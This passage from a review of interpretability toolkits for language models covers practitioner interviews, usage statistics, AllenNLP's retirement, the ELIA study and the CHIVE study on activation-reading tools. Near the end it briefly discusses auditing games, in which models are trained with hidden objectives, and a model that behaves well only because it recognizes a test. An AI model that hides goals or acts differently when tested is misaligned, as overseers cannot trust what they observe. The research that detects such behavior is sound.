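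Dhaini and colleagues conclude that wider adoption requires clear definitions and frameworks built around users. The main objection is that they interviewed only people with experience of explaining models, who can say what makes the methods frustrating but not what keeps everyone else from starting. The case for better definitions is also thin. Seven of the fifteen interviewees used "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably, but the paper describes no project that failed because people used the terms differently.

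### Explaining a model to colleagues

Practitioners often have to show the explanations they compute to other people. For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), Hong, Hullman and Bertini interviewed 22 people from 20 companies and described interpretability as work shared among three roles. Model builders design and test the model. Model breakers, such as domain experts, product managers and auditors, look for faults in it but may know little about machine learning. Model consumers, such as doctors and loan officers, use its output to make decisions.

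Much of this work happens without an explanation method. In heavily regulated industries such as banking, some builders and auditors wrote a document before a model was built, explaining what each input meant and why using it carried no legal risk. In healthcare, one data scientist needed several discussions with doctors to learn which information they could act on. A ranking of 200 features was useless to the doctors because they always looked at the same five things.

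Another team gained its users' trust by restricting the model so that a higher grade average or law-school test score could never count against an applicant. Users could see that this was reasonable without interpreting an attribution, and the guarantee covered every applicant, unlike an attribution for one applicant.

The builders had also tried LIME and SHAP, and many were uneasy about them. One data scientist reported that LIME gave "very different results, each run", depending on the random seed and the chosen features. SHAP gave him consistent results, but he doubted that consistency was good enough.

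Hong and colleagues argue that interpretability is largely about building trust between people, and that tools should support communication as well as analysis. But people may trust a model for reasons unrelated to how it works. Some interviewees suggested that simply including an explanation reassured others because it looked like due diligence. An unfaithful explanation could reassure them just as well. One design manager worried that people in his organization trusted AI because everyone around them did, and then built further systems on that assumption.

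For *From Discovery to Adoption*, Ashtari, Mullins and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 practitioners who work with text at one large technology company. The practitioners' tasks varied, but their difficulties were nearly identical and came from formulating the problem, investigating it with other people, and working across teams without standard practices.

Ashtari and colleagues then showed early design ideas to seven practitioners. They concluded that even self-described experts are "perpetual intermediates", who get past the basics of explanation methods but never fully master them, and who need regular help while they work, however experienced they are. This is a strong claim to base on seven people at one company. Staff at a large technology company may also have less trouble with installation than people elsewhere, because they have engineers who can get software running. The findings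 still carry some weight because two of the researchers, Tenney and Wexler, had led work on the Language Interpretability Tool. They had good reason to look for problems with software, but traced most of the difficulties to how people work.

*How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?* reports similar problems across more companies. Habiba, Habib and colleagues (2024) interviewed 14 practitioners at 11 companies and sorted their challenges into eight categories. Communicating with non-technical people and the lack of standardized approaches came up often. The interviewees frequently used SHAP and LIME to understand their own models, but typically tailored their approach when someone else needed the explanation.

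Habiba and colleagues conclude that industry lacks a standardized framework for explanations. But their results suggest that a single framework would have limits, because practitioners moved away from standard methods when they had to satisfy other people. Dhaini's interviewees asked for both common standards and explanations tailored to each kind of user. These requests are compatible if the standards specify how to test an explanation but not how to present it.

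### Choosing a method and checking the result

The 2026 survey counted how many people had each difficulty, and respondents could select more than one answer. The table converts the published percentages for the 34 users of explanation methods into numbers of people.

| Difficulty | Respondents (of 34) |
|---|---|
| Not knowing how to check an explanation's quality | 15 |
| Understanding the results or explaining them to end users | 15 |
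| Fitting the methods into an existing workflow or system | 13 |
| Computing power or data | 10 |
| Choosing the method's parameters | 9 |
| Choosing a method | 8 |
| Finding an easy ready-made implementation | 4 |

Finding code was the least common difficulty, but the survey probably understates this barrier because it covered only projects in which people had managed to use an explanation method. Eighteen respondents chose a method because it was easy to implement or had good documentation, 16 because it was popular, and only 10 because rigorous research supported it. People who choose the methods that are easiest to install will rarely report problems with installation. The available software can therefore determine which explanations people see, even when it doesn't stop them from producing any.

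Many respondents had no good way to check whether their explanations were correct. Fifteen compared them with expert knowledge, 12 used a quantitative metric and four ran a user study. Eight didn't check, and five of those assumed the explanations were correct because they matched their expectations.

Comparing explanations with expert knowledge can easily mislead a developer. If a model meant to assess patients' symptoms has instead learned to recognize the hospital's letterhead, a doctor will reject a faithful explanation of its predictions. The developer might then discard the explanation and keep the faulty model.

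Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that researchers have worked in the wrong order, inventing methods before defining what an explanation should achieve and how to tell whether it does. They want the field to prioritize definitions, required properties, evaluation and practical use. They answer the objection that deep learning progressed for years without much theory by arguing that better models at least scored higher on benchmarks, whereas explanation methods have no such signal. This reply is convincing, but it supports measuring explanations more than it supports defining them first.

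A stronger objection comes from their own survey, in which most respondents benefited from explanation methods without any of these foundations. Moshkovitz and colleagues caution that satisfied users may have been more willing to respond, and that earlier research found practitioners can be enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstand. The results also reflect the experience of researchers more than that of companies, because 24 of the 34 respondents were academics and only six worked in industry.

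### What researchers get credit for

Orgad and colleagues think part of the problem is how the research community rewards work. Conferences accept papers on new interpretability methods without requiring a demonstration that anyone can use the methods, and reviewers may dismiss a practical application as "merely engineering". Elsewhere in machine learning, a new method usually has to outperform earlier ones on an established benchmark, but interpretability has no generally accepted equivalent. Even at a 2025 workshop devoted to making interpretability actionable, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who considered the work insufficiently actionable.

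The literature survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues partly supports this. Of 617 papers on explaining models from three major machine-learning conferences, 77% proposed a new method as their main contribution and 11% reported a user study. But 76% also claimed to demonstrate a practical benefit, such as debugging a model or finding a spurious correlation. Researchers evidently do have an incentive to show that their methods are useful, but they rarely test whether the methods are useful to anyone else.

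These figures come from Gemini's answers, which matched the researchers' own in 22 of the 25 cases they checked. An error rate of around 12% doesn't change the conclusion that most papers propose new methods, but it is as large as the reported share of user studies (11%), so that share could be quite inaccurate.

Orgad and colleagues also blame the methods themselves. Researchers often test them on small models and simplified tasks, such as predicting a single next word, and compare them only with other interpretability methods. A developer who wants to change a chatbot's behavior will first try rewriting its instructions or training it further. On the AxBench benchmark, these approaches often steer language models better than interpretability methods do. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that many lines of research lack decisive evidence that interpretability beats the alternatives. Ignoring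 it may therefore be sensible for many developers.

The third group of barriers concerns deployment, chiefly the specialist knowledge that the methods require and their need for a model's weights.

Orgad and colleagues propose judging interpretability research by the decisions it makes possible. Such research could give a developer a method for removing an unwanted behavior, or an auditor a summary that shows whether a system meets a requirement. They want papers to name the intended audience, specify an action and, where possible, test it against ordinary alternatives.

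Orgad and colleagues attribute the best objection to David Bau, who defends curiosity-driven research because nobody can yet predict which techniques will prove useful. One of their own examples supports him. A 2021 study described certain layers of a language model as a kind of memory but recommended no specific action, and other researchers later used the idea to edit facts stored in models. A strict test of actionability would have counted against that study. Orgad and colleagues accept that exploratory work should continue and ask only that the field keep track of what it leads to. Their account of incentives rests largely on their own experience of the field, and nobody has shown that rewarding different papers would lead more practitioners to use the results.

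### Regulation as a motive

European data-protection law already restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people, and requires safeguards such as human intervention. The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of certain individual decisions. Its further obligations for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For products covered by Annex I, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the date as August 2028. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter from these obligations, so it may not have been delayed.

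So far, few people cite the law as their reason for explaining models. One of Dhaini's 15 interviewees mentioned compliance as a motivation, as did three of the 34 respondents in the 2026 survey. Hong and colleagues heard it from a large proportion of their interviewees in 2020, probably because many worked in banking, finance or healthcare. The importance of regulation seems to vary widely by industry.

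Stricter rules won't necessarily lead more people to use interpretation toolkits. One practitioner in the 2023 study of software quality was working on an application with regulatory constraints and chose an interpretable model instead of an explanation tool. This is reasonable if a simple model is accurate enough, because its user can read the decision rule directly instead of defending an approximation of it. All nine people in the 2026 survey who used only interpretable models said that these had helped moderately or significantly. This option isn't available for tasks that require a large language model.

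### How much of the difficulty is a matter of code?

The 34 respondents to the 2026 survey reported 74 difficulties in total. Four of these, or 5%, concerned the lack of an easy implementation. Adding the 13 reports of trouble with existing workflows brings the share to 23%, and adding the 10 about computing power or data brings it to 36%. The two higher figures are generous estimates of what better software could fix, because a workflow problem may be about who has time to look at explanations, and a faster library doesn't supply missing data.

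By this rough count, code accounts for between a twentieth and a third of the difficulties users report. The interviews by Dhaini and colleagues gave a similar result, with one challenge in ten clearly about software and three partly about it. The share could be higher among people who have never used an explanation method, but almost none of these studies included them.

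## Which design choices affect whether a toolkit is used?

Wallace and colleagues won the award for best demonstration paper at a major NLP conference in 2019 for AllenNLP Interpret, a toolkit that runs on the AllenNLP library. In 2022, the Allen Institute for AI stopped updating the library, and the toolkit could no longer keep up with new models.

Depending on another library is the design choice that most clearly affects whether a toolkit is used, because people can't use a toolkit that won't load their model. There is much less evidence on interfaces and documentation, mainly a few interviews and one small user study.

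### What happened to AllenNLP

The Allen Institute for AI wound down AllenNLP over a few months in 2022. The library's *Releases* page lists a "notice of future sunsetting" among the changes in version 2.10.0. The last version, 2.10.1, followed on 18 October, according to the institute's *allennlp 2.10.1* (2022). By then the library was in maintenance mode, which its documentation defines as no new features and no upgrades to the other software it relies on. The institute promised to answer questions and fix bugs until 16 December. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, dates the last code change to 22 November and lists the repository as archived, meaning read-only.

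The institute called AllenNLP a big success, but wanted to move on to new projects because the field was advancing quickly. It recommended replacements for most parts of the library, but wrote that "there is no alternative" for AllenNLP Interpret and a set of fairness tools, and asked for a dedicated maintainer for them. The request is still on the archived front page, so apparently nobody took over. Captum and Google's Language Interpretability Tool (LIT) could already produce saliency maps, so "no alternative" was an overstatement, but moving an AllenNLP model to either would have required new code.

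The last versions of AllenNLP require PyTorch versions below 1.13 and Transformers versions below 4.21. Transformers has since reached version 5. The versions that AllenNLP supports predate Meta's first Llama model, released in 2023, so they contain no code for it. A user could remove the limits, but the toolkit might then fail, since an earlier update to Transformers had already broken its method of finding RoBERTa's embeddings. The developers were still improving the toolkit when they announced its retirement in version 2.10.0, which also made the saliency code compatible with graphics processors.

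Anyone could download the code for AllenNLP's web demo, but by default the demo sent its requests to the Allen Institute for AI's servers. Users could run a model locally instead, but that required a working copy of AllenNLP.

None of this shows that people disliked AllenNLP Interpret. Its developers saved a lot of work by relying on AllenNLP's common formats for losses and embeddings, and this dependence became a problem only when the institute's priorities changed.

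### Hugging Face or plain PyTorch

Most newer toolkits run on Hugging Face's Transformers or directly on PyTorch. Both have far more users than AllenNLP had, so they are less likely to disappear. Inseq and Interpreto can explain many Transformers models without adaptation. Captum needs only PyTorch, so it also works on models written from scratch, but the user may have to specify where the embeddings are.

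Building a toolkit on a large host library carries risks, such as the change in Transformers' layer outputs that silently broke steering experiments. It also doesn't guarantee that people will use the toolkit. The library transformers-interpret was made for Hugging Face models. A 2026 copy of pepy.tech's *transformers-interpret* page shows 1,046,487 downloads since the library's release but only 4,498 in the latest 30 days. Transformers, its host library, is more popular than ever, so the low recent figure must have another cause, perhaps competition from other toolkits or a lack of new features.

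### An application, a library or a website

LIT, Captum and the feature-browsing website Neuronpedia have different interfaces, so a newcomer who can't program can do much more with some than with others.

| Form of access | Example | What a newcomer can do without code | What still takes code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphical application | LIT | Edit a text, rerun the model, view saliency maps and compare two models | Connecting a model and a dataset |
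| Notebook library | Captum, Murano | Read a notebook that someone else has run | Everything else |
| Hosted site | Neuronpedia | Browse features and steer the models on the site | Anything involving the user's own model |

Before anyone can use LIT, a developer has to write Python code that connects it to a model. After that, a colleague who knows the subject but can't program could replace "her" with "his" in a sentence and see at once whether the prediction changes. Google later added a view for large language models. The user selects part of the model's answer, and LIT shades the prompt by token, word, sentence or paragraph. This helps prompt writers find out, for instance, which of several worked examples the model is relying on. The view uses gradients, so it works only with models whose weights are available.

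Neuronpedia requires no setup, but it covers a fixed selection of models and operations. In their comparison of toolkits, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the site could record activations and test what information they contain, but found no support for analyzing attention. A user can strengthen a feature and watch the text change, but can't use patching to find out which attention heads a model needs for a task.

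A library like Captum requires users to write code from the first step, but it lets them explain models that no website hosts and change any part of the procedure.

A hosted service can also be unavailable to some people. One researcher from Iran told interviewers that sanctions prevented them from using Weights & Biases, a commercial service for tracking model training. Open-source code that runs on the user's own machine is harder to block.

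People who use a toolkit without writing code still need to understand its output. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) describes LIT and several similar tools as interfaces for experts, even though their users mostly click and type. No study seems to have given the same task to people using all three forms of access, so the table shows what is possible rather than what newcomers manage in practice.

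### Jargon, tutorials and room to customize

Moshkovitz and colleagues found that practitioners often choose an explanation method because it is easy to implement or well documented. For *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks*, Zohra and Johnson (2025) interviewed people who debug neural networks about their tools, for 30 to 45 minutes each. The interviews give an idea of what bad documentation is like for a user.

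The paper's example is CheckList. It gives no reference for the tool, but this is probably the library of that name that tests language-processing models. The library generates many similar sentences from templates and checks the model's answers, for instance whether a review's rating stays the same when only a person's name changes. It tests behavior and doesn't explain it, but its users face much the same learning problem as users of an interpretation toolkit.

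One interviewee complained that CheckList's documentation had so many abstractions "that there's a lot of tool-specific jargon you need to know". The interviewee also found the tutorials not clear enough, and took a lot of notes before fully understanding how to use the tool. The paper doesn't list the confusing terms, but the interviewee may have meant the names of CheckList's test types, which are "minimum functionality", "invariance" (the answer shouldn't change) and "directional expectation".

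Abstractions like these also make a toolkit general. AllenNLP Interpret could explain a tagger and a classifier with the same code, but a newcomer first had to learn what a Predictor and an instance were. The interviewees mostly preferred tools they could adapt. One chose Comet ML over Weights & Biases, a similar service, because Comet ML let users program their own charts. The same person knew of existing debugging tools but preferred to have ChatGPT write code for the problem at hand. Another had written scripts to record the details of every failure in a table.

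Several interviewees also distrusted tools that try to do everything. The one who had struggled with CheckList argued that the more an integrated tool does, the more assumptions it has to make, and the sooner one of them will fail. AllenNLP Interpret made one such assumption, that people would keep building models in AllenNLP. Another interviewee thought a combined tool for testing, debugging and repair would be hard to maintain as datasets and domains changed. Yet the interviewees wanted more automation. One asked for a tool that responds to rising test error with advice, such as lowering the learning rate or adding data.

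Zohra and Johnson call their findings preliminary. Their sign-up survey drew 228 responses, of which 172 passed an attention check, but it had led to only four interviews. All four interviewees were academic researchers, one of whom also had industry experience. The pair selected them partly for their detailed written accounts of past debugging, so the interviewees were probably more skilled than most users. People who can write their own scripts will naturally prefer flexible tools, but a product manager who wants to know why a chatbot gave a strange answer may well prefer a tool with fewer choices.

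### ELIA's written explanations

Another way to help newcomers is to explain the charts in words. ELIA, which Eidt and Feldhus presented in February 2026, is a web application that runs three kinds of analysis on OLMo 2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters:

- **Attribution.** ELIA uses Inseq to produce a heatmap of an attribution matrix by one of three methods, including integrated gradients.
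- **Function vectors.** ELIA averages the model's final activations over example prompts for each kind of task, then shows in a three-dimensional plot which average a new prompt most resembles.
- **Circuit tracing.** ELIA draws a graph of the features that connect the input to the output, using a kind of sparse autoencoder.

A second, larger model, Qwen2.5-VL, receives a picture of each chart with a summary of the main numbers and writes an explanation in plain language.

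ELIA then checks the explanation. Qwen extracts the factual claims from its own text, and a program compares the numerical ones with the data behind the chart. For vaguer claims, such as what the early layers do, Qwen itself judges whether they are plausible. Across all analyses, 628 of 667 claims (94%) passed. Attribution heatmaps had the lowest pass rates, at 87% to 92%.

This check mostly tests whether the text matches the chart, although Eidt and Feldhus call it a test of faithfulness. If integrated gradients gave the wrong word a high score, an accurate description of the heatmap would still pass. The check can also pass text that claims more than the chart shows. One explanation claimed that the word "of" connected "capital" to "France", "ensuring" that the model answered "Paris". ELIA marked this as verified because the attribution of "of" was above a threshold, but that doesn't show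 whether the answer depended on the word.

The main worked example has a similar weakness. ELIA places the prompt "The capital of France is" close to the category for country capitals, but this prompt is one of the five examples that define the category, so a high similarity is to be expected.

### What the students learned from ELIA

Eidt and Feldhus tested ELIA on 18 undergraduate computer science students, most of whom had little or moderate experience with language models. Each student spent about an hour using all three analysis pages. The students rated the pages for visual clarity, ease of use and plausibility on a five-point scale, and answered three multiple-choice questions per page.

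Students rated the pages for function vectors and circuits significantly higher than the attribution page. The heatmap had the lowest median in the study, a 3 for ease of use, while the three-dimensional plot got a 5 for clarity. Eidt and Feldhus conclude that users prefer interactive displays to static ones. However, they describe their own heatmap as interactive, and the pages also differed in what they showed. The students may have found the plot's labeled points easier to read than the heatmap's grid of scores. Even on the better-rated circuit page, the main graph often overwhelmed them.

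Novices answered 95% of the questions correctly, intermediate users 98% and the most experienced users 100%. The correlation between experience and score was 0.30, which was not statistically significant. Eidt and Feldhus take this as a sign that the written explanations helped novices catch up.

That conclusion is stronger than the study supports. The paper describes no group that used ELIA without the written explanations, so the students might have done as well with the charts alone. The questions may also have been easy. Novices averaged 95% on nine questions, missing fewer than half a question each, so experience could hardly have raised scores further. With only 18 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.47 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of experience. The students also frequently relied on the person running the session for context, which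 may have raised their scores.

Eidt and Feldhus describe their study as limited to subjective ratings and short-term use, though it also included an objective but easy quiz. Subjective ratings are a reasonable way to find out which page confuses people, and the heatmap clearly confused students. But ratings can't show whether an explanation is correct, because students can't know what OLMo actually relied on. A better test of the written explanations would be to hide them from half of the students and ask everyone harder questions.

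### Downloads, stars and commits

Usage figures might at least show which toolkits people choose, if interface studies are scarce. Several services publish weekly or monthly download counts for Python packages. The table uses counts from code.gouv.fr's *Package Usage*, Cloudsmith's *captum*, DepScope's *captum* and *transformer-lens*, and the pepy.tech page, with monthly counts converted to weekly averages.

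| Toolkit | Downloads per week | Date of the count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captum | about 53,000 | mid-2025 | code.gouv.fr |
| Captum | 59,740 | around December 2025 | Cloudsmith |
| Captum | 108,350 | 2026 | DepScope |
| TransformerLens | 19,350 | 2026 | DepScope |
| transformers-interpret | about 1,050 | 2026 | pepy.tech |

Captum evidently gets many more downloads than the other two, but it explains models of every kind, including image classifiers, so its download count doesn't show how many people use it on text. That count may have doubled in 2026, or the services may count downloads differently.

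The pepy.tech figures also include automated traffic, such as test systems that reinstall a project's software after every code change, so they don't measure how many people use a toolkit. A team whose system does this 50 times a day adds 350 downloads a week, while a researcher who installs a toolkit once and uses it all year adds one. According to PyPI Stats, another counting service, some organizations keep complete copies of the Python package index, which automatically download every new release. This raises the counts of toolkits that release often. piwheels' *transformer-lens* page lists at least 25 versions of TransformerLens between June 2024 and June 2025, whereas DepScope counts 11 versions of Captum in total.

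Some downloads happen because another package depends on the toolkit. Cloudsmith counts 65 projects that depend on Captum. DepScope lists LIT's package among TransformerLens's dependencies, so some people may have LIT on their computers without having opened it.

Activity on GitHub, where most of these projects keep their code, does not directly measure how much a toolkit is used. In 2025, Ecosyste.ms' *github.com/pytorch/captum* page showed 1,008 changes to Captum's code by 125 people and 5,416 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to find again. Code changes reflect the developers' work, and a project can keep gaining stars after development stops. AllenNLP had 11,697 stars in May 2024. A later copy of its repository data showed 11,887 in November 2025, more than twice Captum's total, although its code had last changed three years earlier.

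Citations also don't reliably show use, because researchers cite toolkits that they didn't use. For example, Eidt and Feldhus cite both LIT and Inseq, but only Inseq is part of their tool, ELIA.

Even a perfect count of a toolkit's users wouldn't show whether they understood their models any better, because it would include developers who misread a saliency map as well as those who read it correctly. Heavy use might even be a bad sign if people keep running new methods because the first explanation made no sense to them.

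### What toolkit papers measure

Papers that present toolkits mostly report what the software can do and how little code it takes. Wallace and colleagues counted the lines needed to add SmoothGrad or a new model. Larson reported how many architectures TransformerLens supports, and Dumas did the same for nnterp. These figures are easy to collect and useful to anyone checking whether a toolkit will load a particular model.

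Besides the patching experiment, Murano's developers, Bayat Makou and colleagues, counted the statements needed for two other tasks, leaving out imports, comments, printing and shared setup. Steering with the truth direction took 10 statements in Murano and 14 in NNsight. Finding a feature for California and steering with it took 13 in Murano and 24 with SAELens alone. The developers state that these counts don't measure usability or reproducibility. They also say that they did not evaluate how long users take, how many errors users make, how much memory the software needs or how hard it is to add a new method.

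Shorter code may not be easier to write if its functions are unfamiliar. A Murano user needs to know that `SAEEncode` records feature activations and that `sae_steer` builds the step that changes them. Someone who already knows PyTorch might write 24 familiar statements faster than 13 unfamiliar ones. But shorter code leaves fewer places for mistakes, such as steering only the first prompt in a batch, and this might matter more than the typing it saves. Murano's developers could test whether it helps by asking a dozen researchers to run the same patching experiment in Murano and in NNsight, then recording how long each took and how many got the right heads.

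## Do toolkits help people find and fix model failures?

Suppose a classifier labels a glowing film review as negative, and a saliency map highlights the words "3 out of 10" in the sentence "3 out of 10 people in my row were crying." The map suggests that this phrase caused the error, which the developer can check by deleting it and running the model again. If the label changes, they still have to repair the model, perhaps by training it on reviews in which such phrases aren't ratings, and then check that the repair worked and broke nothing else.

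The useful measure of a toolkit is uplift, the improvement in a person's or agent's performance on a task when a tool is added. User satisfaction is not enough to show uplift, because users don't know how they would have done without the tool. A tool can be good at suggesting causes of a failure without helping anyone tell which are correct, and a correct diagnosis may not lead to a repair. Most of the evidence concerns suggested causes and whether they are correct, and very little of it follows a failure through to a repaired model.

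### What data scientists notice in a chart

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues planted faults in a dataset and gave it to eleven data scientists at a large technology company, along with a model trained on it and one of two tools. The data came from the 1994 US census, and the model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Six participants used a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up one curve per input, so users can read the curves directly. The other five used SHAP to explain a model built from decision trees. The data was a table with columns such as age and occupation, so the study doesn't directly concern text.

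The researchers had replaced the ages of 10% of the people with high incomes with 38, the average, so the model learned that being exactly 38 predicts a high income. Explanations are supposed to expose this kind of spurious cue, but only four of the eleven participants questioned it. One of the others saw that 38 had the strongest effect and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

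| Problem | Participants who noticed, of 11 |
|---|---|
| Ages replaced with 38 | 4 |
| One kind of employer listed under three names | 1 |
| Education included twice in different forms | 3 |
| Working hours cut into arbitrary ranges | 3 |
| A model trained on 1994 data may not suit the present | 10 |
| Twenty misclassified people are too few to plan improvements from | 8 |

People hardly need a tool to raise the last two problems, which are a matter of common sense. The first four were in the data itself, and participants noticed them 11 times out of a possible 44, even though Kaur and colleagues gave credit for any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more tests. Participants still rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average.

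The researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists and showed about half of them charts in which the names of the most and least important inputs had been swapped. People who saw these charts had less confidence in the model, but they rated the explanations as no less reasonable than those who saw the unaltered charts did, and they were about as willing to deploy the model. Across the whole survey, only 18% gave the model a low rating for deployment. One respondent who saw the unaltered charts approved of the model linking being widowed to higher income, reasoning that widowed people are more likely to inherit.

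GAM users read their charts more accurately than SHAP users and found the task less demanding, so the choice of tool matters. However, every participant had a tool, so the study can't show how much the tools helped compared with having none. Someone with only the raw table might have missed the 38-year-olds too. Detection rates may also differ for text, where a reader can compare a highlighted word with the sentence around it. People probably invent reasons for what a chart shows with other kinds of data too, not just tables.

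### Predicting what an edit will do

Researchers can also give a tool to a language model acting as an agent, which lets them test the tool on far more cases. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues did this in *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026) with a pipeline called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). CHIVE looks for odd behavior in a model's answers to ordinary prompts and runs experiments to find which parts of the prompt cause it.

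In one case, the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 explained a script containing a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. The function picks a random whole number from 0 to `max - 1` and adds `min`, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma said 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. After an agent renamed the parameters to `a` and `b` and changed nothing else, Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30.

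Further edits ruled out other explanations and left little doubt that the parameter names misled the model. With the names "upper" and "lower", the error rate was 57%. With the original names, it was 93% when the agent removed all the surrounding code, and still 73% when it added a comment explaining what the parameters really do.

CHIVE finds such cases in four steps:

1. The target model, which is the model under study, answers thousands of prompts, 30 times each. Most of the prompts come from real conversations between users and chatbots.
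2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and flags unexpected behavior.
3. An Opus agent makes 10 to 15 edits to the prompt. After each one, another model counts how often the behavior still occurs.
4. A judge model scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the pipeline discards weak cases.

Karvonen and colleagues then turned the experiments into claims, for example that renaming the parameters would change the error rate by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points, and as false if the change was 15 points or less. The false claims were plausible, because the Opus agent had chosen to test each of those edits.

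A second agent, the predictor, reads the conversation and a claim and estimates the probability that the claim is true. The researchers compared its performance with and without one of three tools that read the target model's activations:

- **Activation oracle.** This is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The predictor picks a stretch of the conversation and asks about it.
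- **Natural-language autoencoder.** This model writes a description in words of the activation at a given token.
- **Sparse autoencoder.** For each token the predictor selects, it receives the 15 most active features with their labels.

The scores are AUROC values, which give the probability that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would score 0.5, and perfect ranking would score 1. The table shows results for 1,294 claims about Gemma.

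| What the predictor had | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool improved any predictor's score. Most differences were tiny, but Gemini did significantly worse with either autoencoder. The tools also didn't help Opus on a second target model, Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, whether or not that model wrote out its reasoning before answering.

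The researchers tried several changes to get a better result for the tools, but none produced any uplift. They varied the number of tool calls from 2 to 10 and the tokens per call from 16 to 64, and they had another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, optimize the prompts and settings overnight. They also repeated the test without their quality filters, on 4,433 claims.

### Why the extra information didn't help

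The predictors did use the tools. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus changed its answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones. More than four in five of these changes were towards predicting that the edit would have no effect. Accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones.

Two examples suggest how this happens. In the first, a user asked for a small model to power a chatbot, and Gemma recommended MiniLM, which can't generate text. The claim was that the recommendation would change if the user specified that the chatbot must answer in natural language. The autoencoder's descriptions never mentioned the difference between models that generate text and models that don't, and the predictor correctly concluded that the edit wouldn't matter.

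In the other example, Gemma had to write an introduction to a story headlined "Gilligans Island Star Gave The Crew More Than Expected", and it invented a tale of secret charity. When "Crew" was replaced with "Fans", Gemma no longer wrote about charity. The autoencoder's description of "Crew" mentioned only a 1960s television show, so the predictor again concluded, this time wrongly, that the edit wouldn't matter. A concept's absence from a description is weak evidence in both cases, and a predictor that relies on it will do better on some claims and worse on others.

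A description can also suggest the wrong cause. When a user asked about the goals that people set on the streaming site Twitch, Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from a default setting of an unrelated function. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xQc is one. After reading only the transcript, the predictor had leaned towards thinking that changing the default would make a difference, but the descriptions convinced it that the change would make none.

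The tools usually described both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the resulting behavior, but not the connection between them. Karvonen and colleagues had Opus search the natural-language autoencoder's outputs for any explicit statement that one caused the other. Opus found one for 3 of 479 true claims (0.6%). Searching the descriptions of every token in the conversation, instead of only the tokens the predictor had selected, raised the figure to 1.2%.

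Vaguer hints appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but they raised the predictor's AUROC by only 0.001 over the transcript alone. For `randomNum`, a description that mentions maximum and minimum values is accurate but doesn't help, because those words are already visible in the code and the description doesn't show whether they matter.

The researchers also used CHIVE's experiments to train models to predict how edits would affect their own behavior. The trained models did about as well as Opus reading the same transcripts. They seem to have learned general patterns, not insight into themselves, since a different model trained on the same data did equally well. When the researchers trained models to explain their own behavior in words, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong.

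### Where these tools have helped

All three tools had done well in earlier tests, often called auditing games. Researchers typically train a model to have a hidden behavior, such as pursuing a secret objective or guarding a secret word, and an agent tries to discover it. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that tools like theirs clearly helped in these tests.

They attribute the difference to what the agent has to find. Suppose a model has learned to keep the word "moon" secret, and a user asks it for a hint. The agent can read the activations at the point where the model starts to answer and look for concepts that appear nowhere in the conversation, so "moon" would stand out. In CHIVE's cases, the cause is already in the prompt along with many other possible causes, and none of them stands out.

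This explanation is plausible, though Karvonen and colleagues didn't test it by running both kinds of task on the same model. If it is right, an auditor who suspects that someone has tampered with a model has more reason to use these tools than an engineer trying to explain a puzzling answer. Even the auditor has reason for caution, because results in auditing games can depend heavily on how researchers trained the hidden behavior into the model. A behavior that a model picked up in ordinary training may be harder to spot than one that researchers put there.

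CHIVE also left out the tools that many researchers would try first. The predictor could read activations but not change them, so it couldn't use steering or activation patching. This restriction makes sense because a predictor that could edit the prompt would simply run the experiment and see the answer, and intervening inside the model comes close to doing the same. But it means the result doesn't apply to the experiments that people mainly run with TransformerLens or NNsight. The researchers also didn't test input attributions. A saliency map for Gemma's wrong answer might have highlighted the parameter names, but nobody knows how much that would have helped the predictor.

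A practitioner who wants to know whether the parameter names matter can also rename them and ask the model again, and a full CHIVE investigation costs only about $2 in Opus fees. Activation tools would be most valuable where no simple edit can answer the question, such as when a model may have behaved well only because it recognized a test. The researchers regard their result mainly as a bad sign for such cases. That seems fair, but recognizing a test may be more like guarding a secret word than like misreading a function, since the concept might be active without appearing in the prompt.

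Supporters of these tools often argue that the tools are meant to suggest hypotheses, which users then check in other ways. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a model's behavior. In one, a model answered English prompts in Russian because someone had translated some of its training prompts into English but not the responses. The researchers described each behavior to two older Opus models without mentioning the cause and asked for five guesses. For every behavior, each model named the published cause in its first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts.

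The test covered only four cases, and the people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, so they may have given hints unintentionally. But it shows that suggesting a cause isn't much of an achievement when a language model can do it from a short description. CHIVE tests the harder task of picking the right cause from a list of plausible ones.

### Explaining benchmark errors

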